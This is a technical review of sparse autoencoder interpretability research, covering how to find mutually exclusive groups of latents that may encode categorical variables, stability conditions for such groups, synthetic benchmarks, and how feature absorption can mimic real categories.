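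**Decoder similarity.** In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) clustered the decoder directions of 16,384 latents from Gemma-2-9B, grouping latents that lay close to a shared low-dimensional subspace. Levinson selected 13 clusters of 4 to 26 latents for close study. The six latents in one cluster fell into three sets, roughly for first, second and third person. Another cluster seemed to separate instructions, promotional text and metadata.

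Levinson was looking for blends of several states, so the main test was whether a token's position among the states predicts the next token better than any single latent does. Five of the 13 clusters passed at least one version of the test, and none of three comparison clusters built from random latents did. A group whose latents overlap heavily can still pass, so coverage and overlap need to be measured separately. Decoder similarity can also miss groups, because, as *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* points out, latents covering neighbouring stretches of one curved feature need not have similar directions.

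Sibling latents under one parent are natural candidates for the values of a categorical variable, and the parent supplies the variable's domain. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (2026) links parents to children using a threshold of 0.9 on the conditional probability that they fire together. It drops latents that fire on fewer than 20 of 500,000 samples. That minimum is far too low for judging exclusion, because two siblings that each fire on 20 samples would be expected to co-fire only 0.0008 times by chance.

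A latent that fires on almost every token will look like the parent of nearly every other latent, so the paper also removes any parent whose children make up 5% or more of the dictionary. *Tree SAE* (2026) shows other cases where unrelated latents are linked as parent and child because they consistently fire together, and adds a condition based on reconstruction. Absorption causes the opposite error, because a parent latent that does not fire on a child's tokens loses its link to that child.

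Many published groups are sets of latents that fire together, but a categorical variable needs latents that exclude each other. *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (2026) links latents whose correlation is at least 0.35 and treats each connected set of three or more as a cluster. Clarke and colleagues weight the links between latents by the Jaccard index and remove weak ones until the largest group has at most 200 latents. Exclusive pairs have a negative correlation and a Jaccard index of zero, so neither method can link them directly. They can still end up in the same group through a third latent that fires with both.

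### The mutual-information graph

Mutual information looks more promising because it responds to exclusion as well as co-firing. It measures how much knowing whether one latent fired reduces uncertainty about the other. Bhalla and colleagues calculate it from the four combinations of firing and silence, then divide by the entropies H of the two latents:

NMI = Σ p(a,b) log[p(a,b) / (p(a)p(b))] / √(H₁H₂)

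Bhalla and colleagues treat a latent as firing if it fires anywhere in a sample of text, and keep the top 1% of pairs as links. The Leiden algorithm then divides the graph into communities, with more or stronger links within communities than between them. They drop communities with fewer than four latents, which leaves 814.

Two latents that fire on exactly the same samples have an NMI of 1, but two perfectly exclusive latents that each fire on 1% of samples have an NMI of only 0.002 (mutual information of about 0.0001, entropies of 0.056 each). The score is low because when one latent fires, it rules out the other, which was already very unlikely to fire. Two latents with the same firing rates also score 0.002 if they co-fire about 2.7 times as often as chance predicts. Latents that merely share a topic can easily exceed that, so most strong links in such a graph will be between latents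 that fire together. Bhalla and colleagues accordingly describe their communities as latents that tend to co-activate.

The NMI of exclusive latents rises quickly as the latents become more common. Two exclusive latents that each fire on 30% of samples have an NMI of 0.22. If each fires on 50%, the NMI is 1, the same as for identical latents. A mutual-information graph built within a narrow domain could therefore contain strong links both between exclusive latents and between latents that fire together. NMI does not distinguish the two, so one also needs to record whether each pair's lift is above or below 1.

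### Searching for exclusion directly

No published work from 2025 or 2026 appears to search a dictionary specifically for one-of-K groups. The closest is *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, which groups latents by the couplings J of its Ising model. It runs the Louvain algorithm, a community-detection method like Leiden, on their absolute values. Strong negative couplings therefore bind latents together just as strong positive ones do. For each group G, the average sign of the couplings gives its signed cohesion:

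ρ(G) = average of sign(J) over all pairs in G

Signed cohesion near +1 means the members fire together, and a value near −1 means they exclude each other. The paper calls a large group with strongly negative cohesion "shattered", interpreting it as a continuous feature that the SAE has cut into separate pieces. A one-of-K variable would produce the same signs, so signed cohesion cannot distinguish it from a shattered continuous feature. Signed cohesion also counts a barely negative coupling as much as a strongly negative one, so it cannot replace measuring overlap.

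In a small test with known answers, the paper compared five similarity measures on nine latents, three each for colours, days and temperature. Ising couplings and conditional co-firing separated the three subjects best, while decoder similarity and ordinary correlation failed to separate them. In SAEs trained on Llama-3.1-8B, the couplings within a group generally had mixed signs, which suggests that cleanly exclusive groups may be uncommon.

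Within a fixed domain, a more direct search is to link two latents only if the upper bound on their lift is low, then look for sets in which every pair is linked. A set that is merely connected isn't enough, because latents A and C can fire together even if each is exclusive with B. Of the fully linked sets, those with the highest coverage are the best candidates.

The benchmark by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso can evaluate both the pairwise tests and a search for exclusive sets. The search should recover the 2,688 sets of four siblings, but not the many exclusive sets that mix levels of a tree, such as three siblings and a child of the fourth. Replacing a sibling with its child cannot raise coverage and usually lowers it, so a search that ranks sets by coverage should rank the true sibling sets higher.

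### Checking a group on held-out text

A search through thousands of groups will find some with low overlap by chance, so coverage and overlap should be measured on a different set of documents from the one used to fix the domain, members, merges and firing thresholds.

Levinson's random clusters matched the real ones in size, but overlap depends heavily on firing rates, so comparison groups should match in firing rate too and come from the same domain. A stricter check is to shuffle each latent's firing records between documents, rerun the entire search and record the best group it finds. Repeating this a few hundred times shows how good a group the search can produce when no exclusion exists.

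### Stability across training seeds

Two SAEs trained on the same activations can learn different latents if they start from different random weights. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, matched latents across such SAEs and counted a latent as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with those of the same latent in the other SAE. Only 30% of latents were shared in an SAE with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, and 42% in a smaller one on Pythia 160M.

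Later studies used a looser matching rule based only on decoder directions. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 and found that a latent reappeared in another run about 75% of the time on average. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained three SAEs on Pythia-70m at each of three L0 values and counted a latent as stable only if it had a match in all three SAEs at that L0. About 64% of latents were stable at an L0 of 64, 56% at 128 and 3% at 256. At 256, most latents no longer fired regularly, and only about 16% of those that did were stable.

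A group is less likely to recur intact in another run than any one of its members is to recur alone. If each latent recurred independently with probability 0.75, a group of five would recur intact 24% of the time, and with probability 0.3, only 0.2% of the time. Gerasimov and colleagues found that many latents recur in nearly every run and a smaller number in almost none, so a group made entirely of stable latents should recur intact much more often. Unstable latents also fire less often, on 0.18% of tokens compared with 0.44% for stable ones, so the rare latents that most easily look exclusive are also the least likely to recur.

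To carry a group over to a second dictionary, one can match each member by decoder direction and then check that the matched latents fire on the same tokens. Lim and colleagues found a median correlation of 0.90 between matched latents' activations, and at most 0.03 for the second-best match. One should then measure the matched group's coverage and overlap again on the same domain.

A group can still be a good candidate when some of its members have no match in a second dictionary. Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable latents, taken together, span much the same subspace in every run. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* found that individual latents differed across SAE designs, but the geometry they jointly described was highly consistent. For a one-of-K variable, however, the boundaries between values should also stay the same across dictionaries. To check this, one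 can label each token by the group member that fires most strongly, do the same with the second dictionary's group, and compare the labels. If one dictionary separates French from Spanish and another divides the same text by formality, the divisions probably come more from dictionary training than from a variable in the model.

For this test, the dictionaries should differ in both their random seed and the order of their training data. Google DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose that every SAE in Gemma Scope, a widely used public collection, started from the same seed, so agreement between two of its dictionaries may partly reflect their shared starting point. Paulo and Belrose kept the training data in the same order across runs, as did Lim and colleagues, who think this makes matching easier. Fernandez-Boullon and colleagues found clusters that were stable across random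 seeds, but they used only one SAE and varied the seed of the clustering algorithm.

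## What a sparse autoencoder should learn from a true one-of-K variable

To judge a candidate group, we need to know what an SAE would learn if the model really had a one-of-K variable. We would naturally expect one latent per value. Dorrell showed that whether the training loss of a simple SAE permits this depends on how common the values are and on the angles between their decoder directions. Artificial data provides a second check because its exclusive features are known, so we can count how often each latent fires on the right samples.

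### When a set of latents is stable

Dorrell's theory covers the original L1 design with its encoder removed. The activations f on each token can take any values that are not negative, and training chooses them together with D and b to minimise the average over tokens of

‖x − Df − b‖² + 2λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

Every decoder direction must have length one. A solution is locally optimal, or stable, if no small change to it lowers this loss.

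An arrangement in which each latent tracks exactly one feature is stable only if mixing the latents slightly would not lower the training loss. Mixing latent j into latent k means subtracting ε times latent j's activation from latent k's, and adding ε times latent k's decoder direction to latent j's. These changes cancel in the reconstruction, but they make latent k's activation negative wherever it was inactive and latent j was active. Adding a constant to latent k's activation on every token fixes this, and subtracting the constant's contribution from the bias keeps the reconstruction the same. The constant must be ε times the largest activation that latent j reaches while latent k is inactive.

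With θ_kj for the angle between the two decoder directions, the summed activations change on average by

ε × [(largest f_j while k is silent) − (1 − cos θ_kj) × (average f_j)]

If the bracket is negative, mixing lowers the loss and the original latents are unstable. They can only survive if

1 − cos θ_kj ≤ (largest f_j while k is silent) / (average f_j)

The left side is 0 for identical directions, 1 for perpendicular ones and 2 for opposite ones. Independent sparse latents easily meet the condition, since each often fires strongly while the other is inactive. If latent j fires only when latent k does, the right side is zero, so a parent and child with different directions are unstable.

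Mixing several latents at once gives a stricter condition. Let u_j be latent j's activation divided by its average over all tokens. Each token on which latent k is inactive gives a list of the values u_j for every other latent j. Dorrell's full condition is that the list of values 1 − cos θ_kj must be a weighted average of those lists, with nonnegative weights that sum to 1.

Dorrell also trained dictionaries of two latents on artificial data, varying the angle between the two true directions. The latents noticeably blended the two sources only when the condition predicted they would.

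### The condition for exclusive categories

Now let a variable take value j on a share q_j of tokens and be in its "none" state on the remaining share q₀. Each value has its own latent, which fires at a constant strength. When latent j fires, u_j is 1/q_j. On tokens where latent k is silent, either nothing fires and every u is zero, or one other latent fires and its u is 1/q_j. To reach the required value of 1 − cos θ_kj, the tokens with value j must have a total weight of q_j(1 − cos θ_kj). The "none" tokens take whatever weight is left over, so the weights work out if, for every k,

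Σ q_j(1 − cos θ_kj) ≤ 1, summing over all j other than k

Take four values that each hold on 20% of tokens, with "none" on the other 20%. The result depends on how the other three decoder directions lie relative to the fourth:

| Other three directions | Cosine with the fourth | Sum | Stable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perpendicular to it | 0 | 0.6 | Yes |
| Regular simplex (all four equally far apart) | −1/3 | 0.8 | Yes |
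| Leaning strongly away from it | −2/3 | 1.0 | Just |
| Directly opposed to it | −1 | 1.2 | No |

The last row is easy to check by hand. All the activations lie on one line, with the fourth value at +1, the other three at −1 and "none" at 0. If the bias is at 0, some latent must fire with strength 1 on 80% of tokens, for an average of 0.8 per token. If the bias is at −1, the three values at −1 need no latent, and a single latent fires with strength 1 on "none" and 2 on the fourth value, for an average of 0.6. Training would favor the second solution, which does not have one latent per value.

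In that extreme case, the three opposed values share a direction, so no SAE could distinguish them. But problems start well before that, while the three directions can still be well separated. At a cosine of −2/3 with the fourth direction, for example, the cosines between the other three can be about 0.17.

Positive cosines make the sum smaller. If all the values share a component, such as a general direction for text in a human language, their decoder directions will tend to have positive cosines with each other, which makes the condition easier to meet.

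When the values are rare enough, the angles stop mattering. Since 1 − cos θ is never more than 2, every arrangement is stable if the values other than k always add up to at most half of all tokens. For K equally common values, that requires

q₀ ≥ (K − 2) / (2(K − 1))

The threshold is one quarter for three values and one third for four, and it approaches one half as K grows. If there are four values and "none" holds on one third of tokens, each value holds on one sixth, and the directly opposed arrangement gives 3 × 1/6 × 2 = 1.

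These shares are fractions of all the data the SAE trained on, not of the narrower domain in which an analyst measures coverage. If a group covers 84.5% of a domain that makes up a tenth of the corpus, its members fire on about 8.5% of tokens, and the variable is in its "none" state on the rest. Such a group meets the condition whatever its decoder directions are. The condition therefore rules out very little for the rare latents that most often look exclusive, and meeting it is weak evidence that a group reflects a real variable.

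Real latents also vary in strength, which loosens the condition further. One can replace q_j with latent j's average activation divided by its peak. If every latent sometimes fires at twice its typical strength, the sum of 1.2 in the table falls to 0.6. Dorrell shows that this version of the condition is still sufficient when values sometimes overlap, provided that each value occurs alone on at least one token and at least one token has none of them.

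Decoder directions should also be close to the model's directions for the values when λ is small and the variable has a "none" state. A larger λ shifts the decoder directions slightly because exclusive values are negatively correlated. Values with perpendicular directions in the model therefore get decoder directions that are slightly off perpendicular.

A true variable may even produce more latents than it has values. The condition compares only solutions that use the same latents, so it can't be used to tell whether adding one would help. By Dorrell's separate criterion, an unused latent can lower the loss if the reconstruction error on any token is longer than λ. In the perpendicular example, the L1 penalty leaves an error of length λ along each active value's direction. The bias makes the errors average to zero over all tokens, which leaves an error of 2λ on the "none" tokens. A fifth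 latent could therefore lower the loss by firing only on those tokens. For four equally common perpendicular values, this no longer helps once "none" covers at least a third of tokens. Finding such a latent is not evidence against the variable.

### Variables that always have a value

Some variables, such as the contents of an Othello square, have no "none" state. With no "none" tokens to take up leftover weight, the sum must be exactly 1 for every value. Perpendicular directions are unstable because they give 1 − q_k, which is always less than 1, and directions that lean towards each other give an even smaller sum. Four equally common values in a regular simplex give 3 × 0.25 × 4/3 = 1, which meets the condition.

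The requirement has a simple geometric form. Write d_j for the decoder direction of latent j. Because the shares q_j now add up to 1, the condition for latent k rearranges to

d_k · (q₁d₁ + q₂d₂ + … + q_K d_K) = 0

The sum in brackets must be perpendicular to each of the directions that make it up, so it must be zero. The decoder directions, weighted by how often each value occurs, therefore cancel out.

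An SAE may still give each value its own latent. Suppose the model represents four equally common values by perpendicular vectors of length 1. With the bias at zero, perfect reconstruction needs an average activation of 1. Moving the bias to the centre of the four points reduces this to about 0.87. The four values form a regular simplex around that centre, so the solution with lower activation still has one latent per value, but its decoder directions are different. Decoder directions can therefore point away from each other even when the model does not represent the values as opposites.

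The result can change when some values are more common than others. With perfect reconstruction and enough latents, the best bias is the geometric median, the point with the smallest average distance to the data. If one value occurs on more than half of tokens, the geometric median is that value's point. The bias alone then reconstructs that value, and no latent fires for it. This can also happen below half. For four perpendicular values, three of them equally common, it happens once the fourth covers about 45% of tokens.

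For real SAEs, this suggests two possible signs that a group of latents represents a variable that always has a value. Either the group's decoder directions, weighted by firing rate, roughly sum to zero, or the group has no latent for the most common value. Both signs are inferences from the theory, and Dorrell did not test them. In the second case, the group would cover well below 100% of tokens, and a sample of the uncovered tokens would share one value. For example, an SAE trained mostly on English text might have no latent for English.

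### What the GPT-2 test shows

Dorrell tested the general condition on a public SAE with 24,576 latents, trained with an L1 penalty on layer 8 of GPT-2 Small. The test used 65,024 tokens of OpenWebText, the dataset the SAE was trained on. About 3,700 latents fired on more than 0.5% of tokens, and none of their 14 million ordered pairs violated the pairwise condition. Lowering the cut-off to 0.2% raised the number of pairs to 77 million, again with no violations.

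However, the pairwise condition is easy to pass. A latent that fires on 0.5% of tokens has an average u of 200 when it fires, while the condition never requires more than 2, so it passes if it fires at ordinary strength on a single token where the other latent is silent. Exclusive pairs pass automatically, because each latent fires only when the other is silent. The absence of violations is therefore mainly evidence that no latent fired only on tokens where another fired, and we cannot infer from it whether any latents are values of a categorical variable.

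Testing several latents together is more relevant to categories than testing pairs. Each pair's score is the left side of the pairwise condition divided by the right, so a score above 1 is a violation. For latents that never overlap, the joint score is the sum of these pairwise scores, and with constant strengths it equals Σ q_j(1 − cos θ_kj). A large group can therefore violate the condition even when no pair comes close. Dorrell tested the 25 latents nearest to failing, each against up to 100 others. No set failed on OpenWebText or on three other mostly English collections, where the median score for sets of 100 was between 0.19 and 0.26. The median rose to about 0.6 on French and German Wikipedia, but no set failed there either.

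Two of the 25 latents failed on general code, and three failed on Python. Each failing set from general code contained 20 to 25 other latents, and the worst pairwise score in these sets was only 0.14. The latent that failed fired on almost every space used for indentation, and the others fired at different depths within a run of spaces. In one set, the pairwise scores added up to 1.8, but the joint score was 1.09 because some of the latents overlapped.

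Unfamiliar text also produced pairwise violations. On French text, a latent for foreign words fired so widely that a latent for words such as "as" and "like" never fired without it. On OpenWebText, the second latent almost always fired without the first. The relation between two latents can therefore change completely with the input, even with the same SAE weights. Anyone who measures exclusion on French text with an SAE trained on English should repeat the measurement on text like the SAE's training data. Moving the SAE to another layer also produced violations in some cases, with 146 violating pairs at layer 4, 22 at layer 6, none at layers 7 and 9, and 3 at layer 10.

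Dorrell notes that the conditions are necessary but not sufficient for a dictionary to be optimal. They also assume that every token gets the best possible activations, whereas a standard encoder computes activations in a single step. The two sets of activations agree when the decoder directions are perpendicular, but the directions can't all be perpendicular in a dictionary with more latents than dimensions. The theory does not model TopK, BatchTopK or JumpReLU, which limit activity in other ways.

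### Known exclusive siblings in artificial data

SynthSAEBench, the February 2026 benchmark by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, includes mutually exclusive sibling features, so researchers can check latents against a known answer. Each of the benchmark's 16,384 features has a random direction in a 768-dimensional space, nearly perpendicular to the others. Target firing rates range from 0.05% to 40%. The generator first draws child features more often than their targets require because an absent parent or a competing sibling cancels some of the draws. A child's strength rises and falls with its parent's.

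Under Dorrell's condition, exclusivity among these siblings should not prevent each from having its own latent. Together, four exclusive siblings cannot fire more often than their parent, and no parent fires on more than about 40% of samples, so the sum could not exceed 0.8 even with directly opposed directions. The parents' presence is a separate difficulty.

The recommended SAEs have only 4,096 latents, a quarter of the number of features, because an SAE on a language model probably has fewer latents than the model has features. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) assumes that such SAEs learn roughly the 4,096 most common features. By the benchmark's numbering, these include all the features in the top three levels of the trees and 1,408 of the 8,192 at the bottom, and they cover 992 of the 2,688 sibling groups. An analyst should not expect one latent per sibling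 in the remaining groups.

In the benchmark's documentation, Decode Research defines the scores by pairing each latent with its best-matching feature. Precision is how often the feature is present when the latent fires, recall is how often the latent fires when the feature is present, and F1 is their harmonic mean. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso measure recovery separately by matching decoder directions one-to-one with true directions and averaging the cosine similarities, so a perfect dictionary scores 1.

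They trained five designs at L0 values from 15 to 45, including Matryoshka and matching pursuit SAEs. A Matryoshka SAE has to reconstruct the activation using its first 128 latents, then its first 512, and so on, which encourages it to put general features first. A matching pursuit SAE selects its latents one at a time, subtracting each one's contribution before selecting the next.

Matryoshka SAEs had the best F1, peaking at about 0.88, and the best recovery, despite reconstructing the activations poorly. Matching pursuit had the best reconstruction but poor F1 and recovery. Chanin reports recovery of 0.56 to 0.79 across all the designs and L0 values. Simple classifiers trained with the true labels reached an average F1 of 0.974, so the activations contain most of the information needed to identify the features, and the SAEs fail to use some of it.

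Chanin and Garriga-Alonso report precision and recall for each design only as curves. Raising L0 generally increases recall and lowers precision. The number of active features explains much of this. On average, about 34 features are active per sample, of which about 25 are among the 4,096 most common. Suppose each latent tracks one of those 4,096. In an SAE with an L0 of 45, at most 25 of the 45 active latents can then be correct. An SAE with an L0 of 15 can detect at most 15 of the 25 features.

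*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) ran a smaller comparison on the same benchmark and got a different ranking. It measured recovery by the average cosine similarity between each true direction and the closest learned one, at k = 20 and k = 100.

| Design | Result in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso | Recovery in *Sanity Checks*, k = 20 | Recovery in *Sanity Checks*, k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
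| Matryoshka | Best F1 and recovery | 0.309 | 0.375 |
| BatchTopK | Between Matryoshka and matching pursuit | 0.322 | 0.489 |
| JumpReLU | Slightly below BatchTopK at high L0 | 0.441 | 0.499 |
| TopK | Not included | 0.644 | 0.825 |
| Matching pursuit | Poor F1 and recovery, best reconstruction | Not included | Not included |
| Standard L1 | Poor on every measure in a variant with deeper trees | Not included | Not included |

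Matryoshka SAEs have the best recovery in one comparison and the worst in the other. The studies used different measures, training settings and L0 values, and it is unclear which of these explains the conflicting results. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that Matryoshka SAEs can have many dead latents (latents that almost never fire) when L0 is low, and that a modified training loss reduces the problem. We can't assume from this evidence that any particular design recovers exclusive features best.

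Imperfect precision also affects how exclusive the latents look. Suppose two features never co-fire, and each has a latent with precision 0.88 whose false firings fall on random tokens. When the first latent fires correctly, the second can co-fire only falsely, which happens at 12% of its usual rate. When the first fires falsely, the second fires at its usual rate. The lift is therefore about 0.88 × 0.12 + 0.12 = 0.23, although the true lift is zero. With precision 0.974 it would be 0.05. False firings are unlikely to be entirely random in practice, so the distortion could be larger or smaller. A lift of 0.2 between two latents does not rule out that the underlying features are exclusive.

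### Synthetic sibling groups in a later audit

Chanin used the sibling groups to evaluate Targeted Probe Perturbation (TPP), a common test of whether an SAE separates the classes within a category. On real text, the classes are usually four professions. TPP trains a probe for each class, finds the latents whose removal most degrades one probe, and measures how much more that probe degrades than the other three. A high score could be read as evidence that each value of a categorical variable has its own latents.

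The artificial version used 60 groups of four siblings from the bottom level of the trees. Thirty groups were common enough for the SAEs to learn, and the other thirty were too rare and served as a control. With the usual ten latents removed, TPP's rank correlation across 35 SAEs was −0.03 with recovery and −0.69 with F1 for the common groups. For the rare groups, where TPP should have had no relation to quality, its correlation with recovery was 0.42. Removing 500 latents raised the correlation with recovery to 0.60 for the common groups and 0.71 for the rare ones, so it was still higher for the control.

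TPP's failure was less clear on variants of the benchmark with different firing rates or more variable strengths, where its correlation with recovery for the common groups was 0.65 to 0.77, compared with 0.18 on the standard version. These figures include deliberately damaged SAEs and a perfect one, which are easy to rank, and each variant had only five ordinary trained SAEs. TPP is therefore poor evidence that an SAE has found the separate values of a variable.

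None of these experiments varied exclusivity by itself. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the number of dimensions, the strength and pattern of correlations, firing rates and the spread of firing strengths. They also tried deeper trees, but these had two children per parent instead of four. Chanin's variants changed only firing rates and strengths. The gap between the SAEs and the trained classifiers could therefore come from exclusivity, the parent–child structure, overlapping directions or too few latents.

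The generator already has a setting for exclusive siblings, so a direct test would be simple. One could train SAEs on the same trees with the setting on and off, adjusting the sampling rates so that each feature fires equally often in both conditions. Comparing the sibling latents' precision, recall and recovery would show whether exclusivity makes features easier or harder to learn. The lift between sibling latents with the setting off would show how often an SAE makes features look exclusive when they are not.

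## Telling absorption apart from a real category

In many SAEs, a latent for words beginning with S fails to fire on the word "short" when a separate latent for "short" fires. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) named this effect feature absorption and traced it to the pressure to use few latents. More text and stricter statistics do not help to detect it, because the two latents really don't fire together, even though every occurrence of "short" has both features.

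### How an implication becomes an exclusion

Chanin and colleagues trained SAEs on artificial activations built from four features with mutually perpendicular directions and a strength of 1. One feature was present on 25% of inputs and the other three on 5% each. When the features were independent, an SAE with four latents and an L1 penalty learned one latent per feature.

They then made one change, which was to let one of the 5% features, the child, appear only when the 25% feature, the parent, was present. The parent's latent stopped firing on inputs that contained the child. The child's latent fired on the same inputs as before, but its decoder direction became a mixture of the child and parent directions. The latents for the other two features did not change.

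To see why training prefers this, let p be the parent's direction and c the child's. Without the other two features, the activation is p on 20% of inputs, p + c on 5%, and zero on the rest.

| | One latent per feature | Absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Latents that fire on p + c | Parent and child | Child only |
| Reconstruction error | 0 | 0 |
| L0 for the pair | 0.25 + 0.05 = 0.30 | 0.20 + 0.05 = 0.25 |
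| L1 cost of p + c | 2 | 1.41 |
| Average L1 cost | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Lift | 4 | 0 |
| Correlation (phi) | +0.40 | −0.11 |

The L1 cost of 1.41 assumes decoder directions of length one. The child's latent then has the direction (p + c)/√2 and must fire with strength √2 to rebuild p + c. The correlations follow from the firing rates:

before: (0.05 − 0.25 × 0.05) / √(0.25 × 0.75 × 0.05 × 0.95) = +0.40

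after: (0 − 0.20 × 0.05) / √(0.20 × 0.80 × 0.05 × 0.95) = −0.11

Absorption has turned a strict implication into a perfect exclusion. In a million independent inputs, we would expect the two absorbed latents to fire together 10,000 times by chance, but they never would, which puts the upper bound on their lift at 0.0003.

Chanin and colleagues also proved that absorption can set in gradually. Let δ run from 0 (no absorption) to 1 (full absorption). The parent's encoder direction is p − δc and the child's decoder direction is c + δp. On an input p + c, the parent's latent fires with strength 1 − δ and the child's with strength 1, so the reconstruction is

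(1 − δ)p + (c + δp) = p + c

The reconstruction is perfect for every δ, and the summed activation on the joint input is 2 − δ, so each small step towards absorption lowers the loss. The proof allows the child's decoder vector to grow longer than one. If its length is fixed at one, the summed activation is 1 − δ + √(1 + δ²), which also falls steadily, from 2 at δ = 0 to 1.41 at δ = 1.

Absorption can occur without an L1 penalty. In a second experiment, Chanin and colleagues trained a BatchTopK SAE with k = 2 on twelve features: a parent present on 40% of inputs, a child present on 60% of those, and ten independent features each present on 15% of inputs. On average, 2.14 features were present per input, more than the SAE's limit of 2. Absorption lowers the average number of latents needed per input to 1.90, and the SAE learned a clear absorption pattern.

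### Why absorbed latents look like a category

Dorrell reaches the same result from the stability condition, which a parent and child with different directions always fail. The two ways to avoid this, feature splitting and absorption, both turn the hierarchy into mutually exclusive classes, which the training objective readily keeps stable. Feature splitting drops the parent and gives each lower-level category a latent. Absorption keeps the parent's latent for whatever the specific latents don't cover, so a "dog" latent next to a "labrador" latent comes to mean "dog, but not a labrador". On this view, absorption is a kind of splitting in which one class means "not one of the other low-level categories".

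Such a group can score perfectly on coverage and overlap. In the first toy model, suppose the domain is all inputs whose true labels include the parent. The parent's latent fires on 80% of the domain and the child's on the other 20%, so coverage is 100% and overlap is zero. Independent latents with the same firing rates would have a coverage of 84% and an overlap of 19%. Testing on held-out text and retraining with new seeds do little to rule out this error, because the same pressure acts in every training run.

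Real and false exclusion can also occur in the same group. In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs of several sizes on a small model of children's stories. In an SAE with 300 latents, one fired on female words, including "she", "girl" and the names "Lily" and "Sue". In an SAE with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent no longer fired on "Lily" and "Sue", which had their own latents.

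The "Lily" and "Sue" latents are siblings, and they exclude each other because a token cannot be both names. The female-words latent is their parent. Both names are female words, so the parent excludes them only because of absorption, even though the three latents look like values of one variable. One should therefore remove a suspected parent from the group, use its label to define the domain, and measure coverage again. In the toy model, coverage drops from 100% to 20%, so the supposed category was mostly the leftover class.

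Feature splitting can produce sibling latents without a leftover class. In one SAE, Chanin and colleagues found a latent for tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and another for tokens that start with an uppercase "L". A classifier that used both latents to detect the letter had an F1 about 0.08 higher than one that used either alone. The two classes exclude each other by definition and neither latent has unexplained gaps, so absorption does not explain this pair. It remains open whether the model treats letter case as a variable.

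### The latent that skips "short"

The best-documented case of absorption in a language model comes from layer 3 of Gemma-2-2B, in a Gemma Scope SAE with about 16,000 latents and an L0 of 59. Chanin and colleagues found that latent 6510 detects tokens that start with S (F1 of 0.81). It does not activate on "short", although a probe detects the S there and the model can spell the word. Latent 1085, which responds to variants of "short" such as "SHORT", activates instead.

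The decoder direction of latent 1085 has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe for S, about a fifth of latent 6510's. But latent 1085 fires about five times as strongly, so it adds roughly as much of the "starts with S" direction as latent 6510 would have.

Similar directions do not prove that the model uses this component, so Chanin and colleagues tested it by ablation, setting a latent to zero and running the rest of the model. They prompted the model with example words and their first letters, followed by the word to be tested. The score was the model's raw output for the correct letter minus its average raw output for the other 25. They also added the SAE's reconstruction error back in so that inserting the SAE did not itself change the model's output.

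On "short", ablating latent 1085 changed the score by more than 6, while ablating any other latent changed it by much less than 0.5. Removing the probe direction from latent 1085 before repeating the ablation eliminated the large effect. The model was therefore relying on the part of latent 1085 that represents "starts with S", and the fact that latent 6510 was inactive did not mean that this feature was absent.

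### Measuring how often absorption happens

First letters suit this kind of measurement because the correct labels are known for every word. The absorption rate of Chanin and colleagues takes five steps:

1. Train a probe for each first letter on the model's activations.
2. Find the main latents for that letter, starting with the best one and adding another only if it raises F1 by more than 0.03.
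3. Collect the tokens that the probe classifies correctly but on which all the main latents are silent.
4. Estimate the effect of ablating each latent on those tokens. Count a token as absorbed if the latent with the largest effect leads the next by at least 1.0 and has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe.
5. Divide the number of absorbed tokens by the number of tokens that the probe correctly identifies as starting with the letter.

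The second step keeps ordinary splitting, such as the uppercase and lowercase L latents, from counting as absorption. Chanin and colleagues chose the thresholds by inspecting examples, and report that any lead between 0.5 and 3.0 would work about as well. The measured rate is probably an underestimate, since it misses cases where several latents share the absorbed direction or the main latent still fires weakly. The method also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B. Around layer 18, the model copies the letter to the position where it will produce its answer, so ablating a latent at the original word then has little effect.

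By this measure, Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including those on Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. It was more common in wider SAEs and in those with lower L0, with no obvious pattern across layers.

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a suite of tests for SAEs, replaced ablation with a calculation that works at any layer. If latent i has activation aᵢ and decoder direction dᵢ, it contributes aᵢ(dᵢ · p) along the probe direction p. Let M be the total contribution of the main latents and A the total from the absorbing latents. For each word that the probe classifies correctly, the score is

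absorption = A / (A + M)

if M is smaller than the projection of the model's own activation onto the probe, and zero otherwise. The final score is the average over all those words. This version allows for several absorbing latents and for weakly active main latents, but it does not establish that the model uses what the absorbing latents contribute.

At its default settings, the SAEBench score also sets no minimum cosine similarity for an absorbing latent, so many small accidental overlaps could add up. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) is stricter. It counts at most three absorbing latents, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.1. It also reports full absorption separately, which requires the main latents to be inactive and a single other latent to account for at least 40% of the projection. Scores from different papers are therefore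 comparable only if the settings match. SAEBench plots one minus the score, so a high value in its plots means little absorption.

Bussmann and colleagues measured an absorption rate of 0.49 for a BatchTopK SAE with 65,536 latents at an L0 of 40. A general latent in such an SAE is a poor guide to where its feature is present. But this rate is for first letters, and absorption may be more or less common for languages or genres. Chanin left the absorption score out of the audit of SAE benchmarks because it diagnoses one specific failure, so the audit does not show how well the score tracks absorption when the true features are known.

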